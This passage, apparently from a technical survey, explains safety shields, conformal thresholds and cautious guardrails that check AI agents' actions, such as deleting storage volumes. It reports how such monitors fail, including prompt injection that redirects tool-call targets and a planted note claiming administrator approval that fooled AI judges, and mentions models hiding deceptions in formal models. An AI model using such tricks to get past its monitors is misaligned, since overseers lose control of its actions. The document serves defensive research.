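Dickson predicted much of this. He expected AI to help prove theorems, and argued that the hardest part comes earlier, in writing the model and the specification. AI systems can help there too, by drafting models and looking for counterexamples. But the reply's co-author doesn't want to automate the modelling completely, because the model would then contain the AI's mistakes, or its deceptions if it had harmful goals. People would still have to read the model and decide whether to believe it.

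Reuse could make that reading practical. In the scheme that Ciliberto and colleagues propose, a payment tool comes with its model and proofs, and thousands of contracts with different budgets could rely on them. Many more people would then have a reason to check them than would check a single travel contract. But if everyone missed an error, all those contracts would contain it.

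## Shields that remove unsafe actions

With a shield, an agent doesn't have to prove each tool call safe from scratch. The designers do most of that work before the agent starts, and a small program looks up whether each action is safe while the agent runs.

Researchers developed shields mainly for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. They usually model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each next state, and the rewards. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent searches for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns a high total reward. It normally has to try an action to find out what the action does, but there are some actions it should never try.

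Alshiekh and colleagues brought shields to reinforcement learning in a 2018 AAAI paper. Some of them had earlier used shields on conventional control software.

### Computing which actions are safe

The first step in building a shield is to leave out whatever doesn't affect safety. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) does this for a Pacman game. The map has 28 free cells, so for each position of Pacman and the ghost there are up to $2^{28}$ arrangements of coins, about 268 million. The coins don't affect whether the ghost catches Pacman, and leaving them out reduces the model to 4,624 states.

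The designers then state the safety property and find the states from which the agent can still keep it:

1. Mark every state that breaks the property.
2. Mark every state from which, whatever the agent does, the environment could push it into a marked state.
3. Repeat the second step until it adds nothing new.

The unmarked states form the winning region. From any of them, the agent has at least one action that keeps it in the region however the environment behaves. The shield allows exactly those actions.

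Alshiekh and colleagues apply the method to a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve has to keep each new setting for at least three seconds. A level of 94 litres is still within the limits, but opening the valve then could add 6 litres before it can close again, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. Closing the valve could let 3 litres drain before it can reopen, so the shield keeps an open valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres.

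The paper proves that the agent never breaks the property, provided the simplified model covers everything the real environment can do. It also proves that the shield blocks no more than it has to, given that model. If the tank springs a leak that the model rules out, the guarantee no longer holds, because the calculation counts any event outside the model as a win for the agent.

### Filtering before the choice or correcting after it

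A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, so the learning algorithm must accept a restricted set of actions. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. It works with any agent, including one that has finished learning and has no information about the shield. The agent can also rank its preferred actions, and the post-shield then runs the highest-ranked safe one.

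A shield that replaces actions complicates learning. Suppose the agent chooses to open the valve and the shield keeps it closed. The designers can penalise the choice to open it, or they can assign that choice the reward from keeping the valve closed. With the second method, the agent may never learn to avoid opening the valve. Even the penalty doesn't guarantee that the final policy is safe, so the shield has to stay on after training.

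Shields can also speed up learning. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated delivery drone to avoid a second drone. Their shield treated the second drone as if it were trying to cause a collision. The shielded agent never crashed and learned the task in a fraction of the time an unshielded one needed.

### A corridor with no safe move

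The shields described so far are absolute, meaning that they block any action that could lead to disaster, however improbable. Suppose a robot has to cross three cells of a shaking walkway. In each cell it can move forward or wait, and either way it has a 1% chance of falling off. It is safe once it is past the third cell. Since every action could end in a fall, an absolute shield blocks both moving and waiting.

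A probabilistic shield allows actions whose risk is low enough. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) proposed such a shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*. In the version that Könighofer and colleagues describe, the risk of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{\min}(s'),$$

where $V_{\min}(s')$ is the chance of disaster from the next state $s'$ if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. For the walkway, this gives:

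| Cell | Risk of moving forward | Risk of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.97% | 3.94% |
| 2 | 1.99% | 2.97% |
| 3 | 1.00% | 1.99% |

With a limit of 3%, the robot may move forward in every cell and get across.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes a tool whose pre-shield falls back on the least dangerous actions when the limit is too low for any action to pass. This default is sensible for a robot on a walkway, which can't avoid risk by doing nothing, but an agent that can safely leave a storage volume alone doesn't need it.

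Allowing some risk can also improve performance. In a second simulation by Könighofer and colleagues, wind sometimes blew a drone off course near buildings. With a risk limit of zero, the drone learned to fly around the buildings. With limits of 3% and 5%, it took a shorter route between them while keeping a little extra distance from the walls. It also learned faster and earned more reward with these limits than with a limit of zero or no shield.

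### A limit on each step does not limit the run

The table allows the robot to wait in cell 2, since the risk is 2.97%. If it doesn't fall, it is still in cell 2 and waiting again carries the same risk, so the shield lets it wait any number of times. Each wait carries a 1% chance of falling, so after 100 waits the chance of a fall is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. At every step the robot could have kept its remaining risk below 3% by walking on, but the shield never required it to.

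Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge this problem and accept it. They say the alternative, rules that refuse an action because of risks the agent took earlier, even if those risks did no harm, tends to be overcautious and hard to compute. Their argument has some merit, because a robot that has survived 100 waits is in no more danger than one that has just arrived, and the expected-loss rule would treat them alike. But an operator who has promised that at most 3% of robots will fall needs a limit on the risk over the whole run, and so does a company that couldn't survive one disaster.

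Ideally, a shield would make every policy safe and leave unchanged every policy that was already safe. An absolute shield does both. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that, for any limit on the whole run strictly between 0 and 1, there are decision processes in which no shield of the usual kind does both.

The proof needs only five states. Suppose a fair coin sends an agent to one of two rooms. Each room has a safe door and a door that leads to certain disaster, and the limit on the probability of disaster is 50%. A policy that takes the bad door in only one of the rooms meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always ends in disaster. If the shield blocks the bad door in room 1, it interferes with a policy that takes the bad door only there, which meets the limit. If the shield allows the bad door in room 1, it has to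 block the one in room 2 to rule out taking both, and so it interferes with a policy that takes the bad door only in room 2. The right decision depends on what the agent would have done in the other room, which the shield cannot observe.

Heck and colleagues describe several compromises. An optimistic shield calculates as if the agent behaved as safely as possible everywhere else. It never interferes with a safe policy, but it lets some unsafe ones through. A pessimistic shield calculates as if the agent behaved as dangerously as possible. It is always safe, but in their experiments it blocked about as much as an absolute shield.

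A saturated shield is safe and can't allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. In the example, one such shield allows the bad door in room 1 but not in room 2. To approach a saturated shield, the researchers start with one that allows only the safest actions. They go through a log of the agent's past choices and add each choice to the shield if the most dangerous policy it would then allow still meets the limit. The order matters because an early addition can leave too little of the allowed risk for a more useful one later.

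Designers can also build the shield while the agent works, but they have to update it between runs. If they updated it during a run, they could allow the bad door in whichever room the agent had reached. Allowing only one of the two bad doors would be safe, but choosing the door after the coin flip would lead the agent to disaster in either room.

The experiments used small simulated tasks. The table gives results for agents trained only to earn reward. The per-step shield allows a fixed amount of extra risk at each step, and the run-level shield is the one built from logs. Each entry gives the chance of disaster, followed by the share of actions the shield allowed.

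| Task, and chance of disaster with no shield | Limit | Absolute shield | Per-step shield | Run-level shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor, 12.5% | 10% | 0%; 2% | 0%; 2% | 10.0%; 20% |
| Slippery corridor, 12.5% | 20% | 0%; 2% | 12.5%; 74% | 12.5%; 97% |
| Power management, 47.9% | 5% | 0%; 77% | 47.9%; 100% | 5.0%; 85% |
| Drone delivery, 24.0% | 20% | 0%; 21% | 24.0%; 100% | 20.0%; 66% |

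In the last two rows, the per-step shield allowed every action and broke the limit. The run-level shield met every limit and allowed more actions than the absolute shield, but not always. With a limit of 5% in the corridor, both shields allowed only 2% of actions. Speed wasn't an obstacle, since even the version that updates itself between runs handled at least 700 queries a second on models with up to 87,000 states.

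### Carrying a budget through the run

Another approach gives the agent a risk budget at the start and tracks how much of it remains. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does something similar for environments whose safety-related probabilities are known. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues extend this method to probabilities that designers must estimate from data.

Let $y$ be the agent's current budget, the chance of breaking the safety property that it may still run. Before acting, the agent assigns a budget $v(s')$ to each possible next state. Each has to be at least as large as the lowest risk achievable from that state, and disaster itself always needs a budget of 1. For a single action $a$, the shield requires

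$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\, v(s') \le y,$$

where $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ contains all the sets of probabilities that the data leave plausible. The agent can also choose randomly between actions, in which case the average has to stay within the budget.

Suppose for now that the 1% on the walkway is known exactly and the robot starts with a budget of 3%. After moving to cell 2, it has at most $(0.03 - 0.01)/0.99$, or 2.02%, left, and it needs 1.99% to finish crossing. Waiting there would leave it with only 1.03%, so the shield makes it move on.

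The shield is provably sound, meaning that every policy it allows meets the limit, even under the worst plausible probabilities. It is also provably optimal, meaning that the best safe policy can still earn its full reward under the shield, or nearly all of it if the designers compute the lowest risks only approximately. This requires each simplified history to match only one real history. A simplified history of Pacman can leave out the coins, for instance, because Pacman's path determines which coins are left.

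This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the agent gives this shield more information. In the two-room example, the agent has to divide its 50% budget before the coin lands. If it assigns 100% to room 1, nothing is left for room 2, and the shield can enforce that choice without guessing what the agent would have done.

### Learning the probabilities from samples

The designers try each action many times in a simulator and estimate a range for the probability of each outcome. Suppose they try moving forward 1,000 times in each cell and the robot falls 10 times in each. The standard 95% range for the chance of a fall is about 0.5% to 1.8%. At the upper end, crossing all three cells carries a risk of about 5.4%, so the designers can't build a shield with a 3% limit, even though the true risk is 2.97%. They would need several million samples to show that the robot meets the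 3% limit, but only a few thousand to show that it meets a 4% limit.

Sampling alone can't show that an outcome is impossible. The method therefore assumes that the designers know either which outcomes can occur or a minimum probability for any outcome that can. Both assumptions are hard to justify for rare disasters. An outcome with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 14% chance of never appearing in 20,000 samples, the most the researchers took for any action in any state.

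The researchers tested the shields on six versions of three simulated tasks: managing a video buffer, crossing a grid with bombs, and playing Pacman. They learned each model with 95% overall confidence. The robust shields met the required safety level throughout, and as the number of samples increased, the agents' rewards approached those earned with a fully known model. With few samples, the shields were overcautious, and in a slippery version of Pacman the researchers couldn't build one. Agents using a shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often earned high rewards but frequently broke the safety limit when samples were scarce.

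These tests measured safety over 15 episodes in each of three training runs, which is a weak check on the strictest limits. One task allowed violations in at most 1% of episodes, but a policy that broke the rule in 5% of episodes would still have a 10% chance of completing all 45 without a violation. The case for the shield therefore rests mainly on the proof.

The 95% confidence leaves a 5% chance that the learned model is wrong. If the limit on the chance of a violation is also 5%, the overall chance could be nearly 10%. An operator that wants a risk below 1 in 10,000 needs both a lower limit and far more confidence in the model.

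*ProSh* (2025) also gives each state a risk budget and doesn't need a known model. But its budget limits expected harm, with later harm weighted less, and the shield enforces it only approximately.

### Language-model agents

A language-model agent can run almost any command and read almost any text, so nobody can list all its states and actions. Pranger and Könighofer's tool needs an explicit list of them, so it works only on small models. Könighofer and colleagues report shields for models with billions of states, but add that real applications may need far more.

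A shield is much harder to compute when the agent can't tell which state it is in, because the shield has to account for every set of states the agent might be in. For example, ten storage volumes, each either live or disposable, have 1,024 possible combinations, and the number of sets of those combinations has 309 digits. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) reduce the problem by dividing the environment into parts and computing a small shield for each. In their experiments, this worked in environments about 100 times larger than earlier methods could handle.

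Dividing the problem helps even more with the volumes. If the rule is never to delete a live volume, each volume needs only three entries: live, disposable or unknown. Like the cautious world model discussed earlier, this small shield treats a volume as live until a lookup shows otherwise.

*MENTOR* (2026) applies shields to language-model agents that use tools. It follows the agent's tool calls through a game like the one for the water tank and works out which calls are unsafe at each point. It can report a verdict to the agent as text, or it can change the probabilities of the model's next words so that the model avoids unsafe tool names and inputs. The second method resembles a pre-shield. But a separate language model translates task descriptions and some tool outputs into the facts that the game uses, so a mistranslation can make the shield fail, as it can with ePCA.

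An agent may also start in a state that already breaks the rules. *SiLR* (2026) notes that a plain safe-or-unsafe test can then block every step of a multi-step recovery. SiLR simulates each proposed action one step ahead and compares how serious the violations are in each part of the system, so it can allow a step that improves the state without fixing every violation. Unlike the water-tank shield, it can't plan for a danger several steps away.

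Absolute shields based on a few well-chosen facts are the most promising kind for these agents, because probabilistic shields need the probabilities of each action's outcomes, which are hard to measure when trials do lasting damage. Deletion requests are also easier for a shield to check at the hosting company's end than at the agent's command line. An agent can send the same request from a command line in countless ways, including through a script that it writes first, but the hosting company receives them all as a single type of request with a volume's identifier attached.

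## Conformal thresholds for acting or abstaining

A conformal method needs only past cases with known answers, whereas a shield needs a model of what each action can do. The conformal method's limit on the error rate holds even if the scores come from a badly calibrated language model.

### Setting the bar from 99 past cases

Suppose people have checked 99 storage volumes and labelled each one "live" or "disposable". A language model, which played no part in the labelling, gives each volume a probability for each label. Split conformal prediction then takes four steps:

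1. Score each of the 99 volumes as one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A high score means that the model did badly.
2. Choose an error level $\alpha$, here 5%, sort the $n$ scores from low to high, and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. With 99 cases that is the 95th smallest.
3. For a new volume, keep every label whose score would be no higher than this threshold.
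4. Delete the volume only if "disposable" is the one label left. Otherwise keep it or ask.

If the 95th smallest score is 0.80, the prediction set includes every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.20. If the model rates a volume 93% disposable and 7% live, the set contains only "disposable", so the agent deletes the volume. If the ratings are 70% disposable and 30% live, the set contains both labels, and the agent asks.

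The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the order of the cases carries no information. The score of the new volume's true label is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It has a 95% chance of being among the first 95, in which case the agent keeps the correct label. The guarantee still holds with a poor model, but the threshold is higher, so the agent keeps more labels and asks more often.

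The same idea works for more complicated situations. In *SafeCommit* (2026), the threshold leaves a set of plausible descriptions of the world, and the agent acts only if the action would be acceptable under all of them, so it doesn't have to know which one is true.

Very low error levels require many labelled cases. The position in step 2 can't exceed $n$, so $n$ must be at least $1/\alpha - 1$. For an error level of 1 in 10,000, that means at least 9,999 cases, and with exactly 9,999 the threshold is the worst score among them. With fewer cases, no recorded score is high enough, so every label survives and the agent always asks. *SafeCommit*'s formula uses the worst score instead. With 99 cases and a target of 1 in 10,000, this would guarantee only an error rate of at most 1 in 100.

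A conformal threshold calibrated on 9,999 cases keeps the error rate at or below 1 in 10,000 only on average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. For the one set the operator has, there is a 37% chance that the threshold's true error rate is above that limit. To be 95% sure that it isn't, the operator needs about 30,000 cases.

### KnowNo

The robot planner KnowNo applied this method to language models in 2023. In one test, a robot in an office kitchen is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model writes four candidate plans, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the probabilities it gives the five answer letters are used as the scores. Scoring whole sentences works badly because longer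 sentences get lower probabilities. If several options pass the threshold, the robot asks a person to pick one of them.

*Robots That Ask For Help* calibrated on 400 labelled scenarios, which took about an hour and a half to label for single decisions. To be 99% sure that these particular 400 scenarios would deliver the promised 85% success rate, the researchers had to calibrate for roughly 89%.

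In the table, the simpler method adds up the model's raw probabilities, starting with the most likely option, until they reach a set total. The researchers tuned that total so that both methods chose the right plan equally often.

| Test | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% |
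| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Sorting food, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of runs |
| | Simpler method | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps, 100% of runs |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |

The kitchen robot met its target for plans but completed only 76% of tasks, because the guarantee doesn't cover an arm that fails to carry out the right plan. The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly.

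Sorting food takes several decisions in a row, and each one affects what the robot sees next. KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole sequences, scoring each by the lowest probability the model gave the right option at any step. This met the guaranteed success rate, but the robot needed help in nearly every run. A worse model also leads to more requests for help. GPT-3.5 tended to favour particular answer letters regardless of the plans beside them. In a version of the kitchen test without the physical robot, it still reached 87% success, but it asked for help 86% of the time.

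### Conformal risk control

KnowNo counts every wrong plan as one error. Conformal risk control limits the average of any loss between 0 and 1, so an operator can count only harmful actions, or give a lost database more weight than a misdirected email. The loss must never increase when the rule becomes stricter. *NL2RCtrl* (2026) also requires the strictest setting to keep the loss within the target in every case. An agent that can safely leave a volume alone meets this condition by blocking every action, but a fast-moving car might have no setting that meets it.

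Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, use the method for agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. A model called the Guardian scores the risk of each proposed step, and the agent carries out the step if the score is at most $\tau$. The program picks the largest $\tau$ for which

$$\frac{(\text{harmful past steps with a score of at most } \tau) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The extra 1 treats the next step as a harmful one that gets through. With 99 past steps and a 5% budget, the threshold can let through at most four harmful ones.

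A second model, the Diagnostician, examines the blocked steps and recommends asking the user, thinking again or giving up. CORA also freezes the user's original goal and treats text on the screen as evidence rather than instructions, so that a malicious pop-up can't redirect the agent.

The researchers wrote 150 tasks that involve misuse, malicious on-screen text or plausible mistakes. With CORA, the agent carried out 80% of steps, including harmful steps that made up 4.4% of the total. AutoGLM, an agent without CORA, carried out 44% of steps, including harmful steps that made up 3.6% of the total. The paper calls the share of steps carried out the "Goal Achievement Rate", but this rate doesn't measure whether the agent achieved its goal. On 150 harmless tasks, CORA interrupted 0.42% of steps. It did worse on MobileRisk, a public benchmark, where it caught 76% of the unsafe cases but also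 flagged 54% of the safe ones.

CORA stayed within its 5% harm budget in a separate test on 1,075 steps. The agent carried out 967 steps, of which 26 were harmful, or 2.4% of all steps tested. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, it would have carried out 922 steps, of which 6 were harmful. The conformal threshold added 45 steps, and 20 of them did harm. Feng and colleagues present the higher number of completed steps as an advantage, but few users would accept that trade if the harm were a payment to the wrong person. The formula picks the loosest threshold that fits the budget, without weighing the value of the extra steps against their harm as the expected-loss rule would.

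### Averages that hide the dangerous cases

An agent can meet a conformal limit, like the limit on average risk discussed earlier, and still get every dangerous case wrong. If 1% of the volumes it proposes to delete are live, deleting all the proposed volumes meets a 5% limit.

The remedy is to calibrate on live volumes alone. With 99 of them and an error level of 1%, the agent would delete on average at most 1 live volume in 100, or 1 in 10,000 of all the volumes it proposes to delete. Finding 99 live volumes by random sampling would mean labelling about 9,900 volumes, but an operator could instead take them from the list of databases that customers are using. However, an agent proposes to delete a live volume only when it looks disposable. Typical live volumes are easier to recognise, so a threshold based on them may be too loose.

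Tool calls have the same problem on a smaller scale. An email call has a recipient and a body, and text from a web page may influence the body but should never determine the recipient. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) found that fields naming a recipient, account or other target made up about 12% of all fields in their data. If all violations fall in these target fields, a 1% limit across all fields allows violations in about 8% of them. In one benchmark, a conformal threshold applied to whole calls with a 10% risk limit kept the overall violation rate at 2.9% but let through every attack on a target field.

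Role-stratified control sorts fields into roles such as target, credential, command and content, and gives each role its own budget and threshold. A field's score is its similarity to the untrusted text minus its similarity to the user's request. If the score is above its role's threshold, the program restores a trusted value or stops the call.

The table averages results over six language models under attack. The researchers replayed recorded runs instead of letting the agents respond to each intervention, so the task figures are estimates.

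| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed if flagged calls stop | Tasks completed if trusted values return | Harmless fields changed or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| One conformal threshold, 10% budget | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| Fixed threshold per argument, no guarantee | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
| Role-stratified control, 1% budget | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

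Compared with the fixed threshold, role-stratified control removes the last 2.1% of successful attacks but interferes with more than four times as many harmless fields. Separating by role seems to matter more than the conformal step. In tests on eight new combinations of models and attacks, without recalibration, both role-stratified control and fixed thresholds set separately for each role stayed within a 2% budget every time.

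Rare roles can also fall short of the minimum sample size. The smallest budget that $n$ cases can support is $1/(n+1)$, and each model's calibration data contained at most 22 credential fields, far too few for a 1% budget. Rahman and colleagues get enough cases by pooling credentials with targets and commands. The certificate then applies only to the pool as a whole, so a bad rate for credentials could again go unnoticed.

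The limit for each role is still an average over attacked and unattacked fields. In the benchmarks, between 85% and 94% of the target fields were attacked. If only 1% of fields were attacked in ordinary use, a system could let every attack succeed and still meet a 1% budget. Calibrating on attacked fields alone avoids this problem, as does calibrating on live volumes.

CORA's budget limits harm as a share of all steps, including blocked ones, so an agent that blocks many harmless steps can stay within budget even if harm is common among the steps it takes. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) reports a simulation in which an earlier method with a 10% target had an error rate of 4.2% over all cases but 14.7% among the cases it acted on. KnowNo's guarantee has the same weakness. The kitchen robot acted alone in 33% of cases, so a 15% error allowance would permit mistakes in up to 45% of those.

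Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue for measuring correctness among the questions a model answers, because users can already see when it declines. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, fix a list of thresholds in advance and compute, for each one, an upper confidence limit on the error rate among accepted answers. They use the loosest threshold whose limit is below the target error rate. If none qualifies, the program reports that the target is unattainable.

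### When no useful threshold exists

Sometimes a target is out of reach however much data the operator collects. Let $\mu$ be the model's error rate when it answers everything, $\alpha$ the highest error rate allowed among accepted answers, and $p$ the share it accepts. The accepted answers contribute at most $\alpha p$ to the total error, and the rejected ones can contribute at most $1-p$. So $\mu \le \alpha p + (1-p)$, which gives

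$$1-p \ge \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, applies this to models that pick out names in news text. To bring the error rate on the cases it answers down to 10%, a model with a 24% error rate must decline at least 15.6% of cases, and one with a 42% error rate must decline at least 35.6%. These figures assume a score that ranks every wrong answer below every right one. Real scores rank answers less accurately. Of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, the three statistical methods Kotte tested could certify between 51 and 80.

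This limit is mild for the volumes. If 1% are live and the target is 1 in 10,000, an agent with a perfect score would need to leave only about 1% of volumes alone. It is harder to find a score that correctly identifies the live volumes and to collect enough cases to prove that it does.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, tested 23 AI judges on instructions from a benchmark for tool-using agents and calibrated each judge to miss at most 5% of violations. Every judge had to block everything because the calibration sample was too small. A 5% target needs at least 19 malicious instructions for calibration, but the benchmark had only 35, and half of them, 17 or 18, were available for this purpose. Even a perfect judge would have had to block everything. At a 10% target, the threshold had to catch every malicious instruction in the calibration half. One of the better judges then missed only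 1% of the remaining malicious instructions, but it blocked 78% of the harmless ones.

A small sample can also make an issued certificate unreliable. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) studies methods that guarantee, with 90% confidence, that the error rate among accepted answers is below a target. The guarantee allows false certificates for up to 10% of all calibration sets, including sets for which the method issues no certificate. A method that issues certificates for only 5% of sets could therefore meet the guarantee even if every certificate were false. In one simulation, certificates were issued for 0.4% of sets, and 69% of them were false. The error rates for the false certificates were typically only 4% to 12% above the target in relative terms. Still, an operator should ask how often a method issues certificates before relying on one.

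Balaji also offers a partial remedy. The standard method tests up to 20 thresholds and divides its allowance for error among them. The new method fixes its thresholds in advance and tests them in order, starting where certification first becomes realistic, so it can use the full allowance at each step. On mathematics problems with 67 to 158 calibration cases, this raised the share of answers accepted from 5% to 16%.

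### Agents change the cases they face

Exchangeability is plausible for a batch of similar photographs, but less so for an agent's steps, because what it deletes today can determine what it finds tomorrow. Lin and colleagues list this among the open problems for conformal methods, and note that calibrating each step separately gives no guarantee for a whole run. A cautious operator can divide the allowed risk among the steps. Keeping the chance of a violation below 5% over 20 steps would require a limit of 0.25% per step, and calibrating to that limit takes at least 399 past violations.

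*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) instead calibrates on complete runs, much as KnowNo does with sequences. Only the runs have to be exchangeable, so the steps within a run can depend on each other in any way. Calibrating for a 5% limit can take as few as 19 runs. But the method assumes that a stricter threshold never makes a run riskier, which may not hold because blocking an action can change what the agent tries next.

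Ray shows that an operator can't learn what a threshold does from records of unguarded runs and has to run the agent with that threshold switched on. Two agents can behave identically without a guard but differ after their first blocked action, when one stops and the other attempts a new violation. In 389 paired reruns, a guard that blocked heavily prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 attacks succeeded only with the guard in place. A lighter guard prevented 29 attacks, but 22 succeeded only with it in place. Some of these new successes may be due to chance differences between runs.

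Selection breaks exchangeability as well. Balaji had a model write up to 32 solutions to each problem and kept the one with the highest score, as an agent does when it revises a plan until a judge accepts it. In three of the four combinations of model and score that issued enough certificates to measure, the error rate among accepted solutions rose to between 1.12 and 1.52 times the target. Calibrating on solutions selected in the same way restores the guarantee, but the system then accepted at most 0.5% of solutions in three of the four main combinations.

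Ray added an adversarial 16-token note claiming that an administrator had approved the action. At a fixed threshold, this raised the share of violations missed by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. An operator who knows the most that any such note could add to the miss rate can subtract that amount from the target before calibrating. This is impossible if the note adds 20 points and the target is 5%, because the adjusted target would be negative. Another option is to recalibrate on the new attacks. This worked for Rahman and colleagues when the attackers' text no longer appeared verbatim for the detector to match, but the detector was then nearly useless, so the program had to interfere with 84% of harmless fields.

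Even without an attacker, a threshold can fail when the kind of work changes. Balaji moved thresholds from school mathematics to other reasoning tasks, and the error rate exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 cases where the new task was harder, but in none of the 27 where it was easier. Kotte moved thresholds between datasets and found violations in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold after each result didn't help with those moves, but it cut violations from 15 of 25 cases to 1 when conditions changed gradually. That method is still unsuitable for an agent that deletes databases, because it corrects the threshold only after errors occur, and a single error could do too much damage.

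A monitor that kept checking its own error rate, and abstained whenever it couldn't certify that rate, had no violations in the same 16 transfers. It needs the right answer even for cases where the system abstained, and Kotte proves that no method can guarantee the target under arbitrary change if it receives results only for the cases it acts on. This requirement is manageable for storage volumes, because a person can inspect the ones the agent left alone.

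In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) start with an agent whose behaviour is known to be safe and use its record to calculate how far a new, untested version may depart from it while staying within the user's risk limit. A company could begin with an agent that deletes only volumes a person has marked as disposable, and loosen that policy as the evidence allows.

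## Dangers the agent has not yet seen

An agent in an unfamiliar situation may lack both the past cases that a conformal threshold needs and the model that a shield needs. If one mistake is final, the agent can't get them by experimenting. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example. In one possible world, action A always earns a point and action B leads to a trap, a state where the agent earns nothing forever. In another, the effects are swapped. If the agent can't tell beforehand which world it is in, every way of choosing does badly in at least one of them. Learning algorithms that explore at random eventually fall into every trap they come across, and the usual proofs that they work assume either that no mistake is fatal or that the world resets.

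The agent therefore needs another source of knowledge. It can reason about which theories of the world remain plausible, or it can ask someone who already knows what is safe.

### The most alarming plausible theory

Suppose an agent wants to delete a volume labelled "staging" and has three theories about the hosting company's storage. Its weight for each theory is the probability it gives that theory given the data so far.

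| Theory | Weight | Chance that deletion does harm | Weight × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate storage: staging and production never share a volume | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Stale labels: some labels are out of date | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
| Shared storage: staging and production often share a volume | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0050 |

The average chance of harm is the sum of the last column, 0.0068. If the stakes are low enough for the operator to accept a 2% risk, the deletion passes. But if the shared storage theory is true, the risk is 50%. Bengio and colleagues therefore base their guardrail on the highest estimate instead of the average.

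Some theory will predict disaster for almost any action, so the guardrail considers only plausible theories. It ranks them by weight and keeps the theory in position $n$ if

$$w_n \ge \alpha\,(w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n),$$

where $w_n$ is its weight and $\alpha$ is the cut-off. The guardrail then uses the highest chance of harm among the theories it has kept.

| Cut-off $\alpha$ | Theories kept | Cautious estimate of harm |
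|---|---|---|
| Above 0.091 | Separate storage | 0.1% |
| Above 0.01, up to 0.091 | Separate storage and stale labels | 1% |
| 0.01 or below | All three | 50% |

The decision depends heavily on $\alpha$, and the mathematics puts a limit on how large it can be. Let $\delta$ be the chance of failure that the operator will tolerate. If the true theory is on the list and

$$\alpha < \delta \times (\text{the true theory's starting weight}),$$

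then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the cautious estimate is never below the true risk, however long the agent runs. The data can be dependent, as they are when an agent's actions affect what it sees next.

The proof works because evidence rarely counts heavily against the truth. If the three storage theories start with equal weights of 1/3, the chance that the true theory's weight ever falls below 1/60, a twentieth of where it started, is at most 5%. For 95% confidence, $\alpha$ must therefore be below 1/60, so the operator can choose 0.015, which drops shared storage and gives an estimate of 1%. For 97% confidence, $\alpha$ must be below 0.01, which keeps shared storage and raises the estimate to 50%.

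A weaker bound avoids the cut-off by dividing the largest number in the last column of the first table by $\delta$ times the true theory's starting weight. This gives a bound of 30% at 95% confidence, but 150% at 99% confidence, which is useless because it exceeds 100%.

If the observations are independent and come from the same unchanging source, the guardrail can use a simpler rule. It multiplies each theory's weight by the chance of harm it predicts, picks the theory with the largest product, here shared storage, and uses that theory's chance of harm as its estimate. With enough data, the true theory almost surely ends up with the largest weight. Any theory with a larger product must then predict a higher chance of harm than the true one, so the estimate is at least the true chance of harm. But the theorem gives no threshold for how much data is enough, so an operator can't tell whether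 the bound already holds.

A good check can make the guardrail less cautious. Suppose a harmless test would detect shared storage 98% of the time if it existed, and the test finds nothing. The weight on the shared-storage theory falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 5,000. The guardrail can now drop that theory even at 99% confidence, and the estimate returns to 1%.

### What the bound assumes

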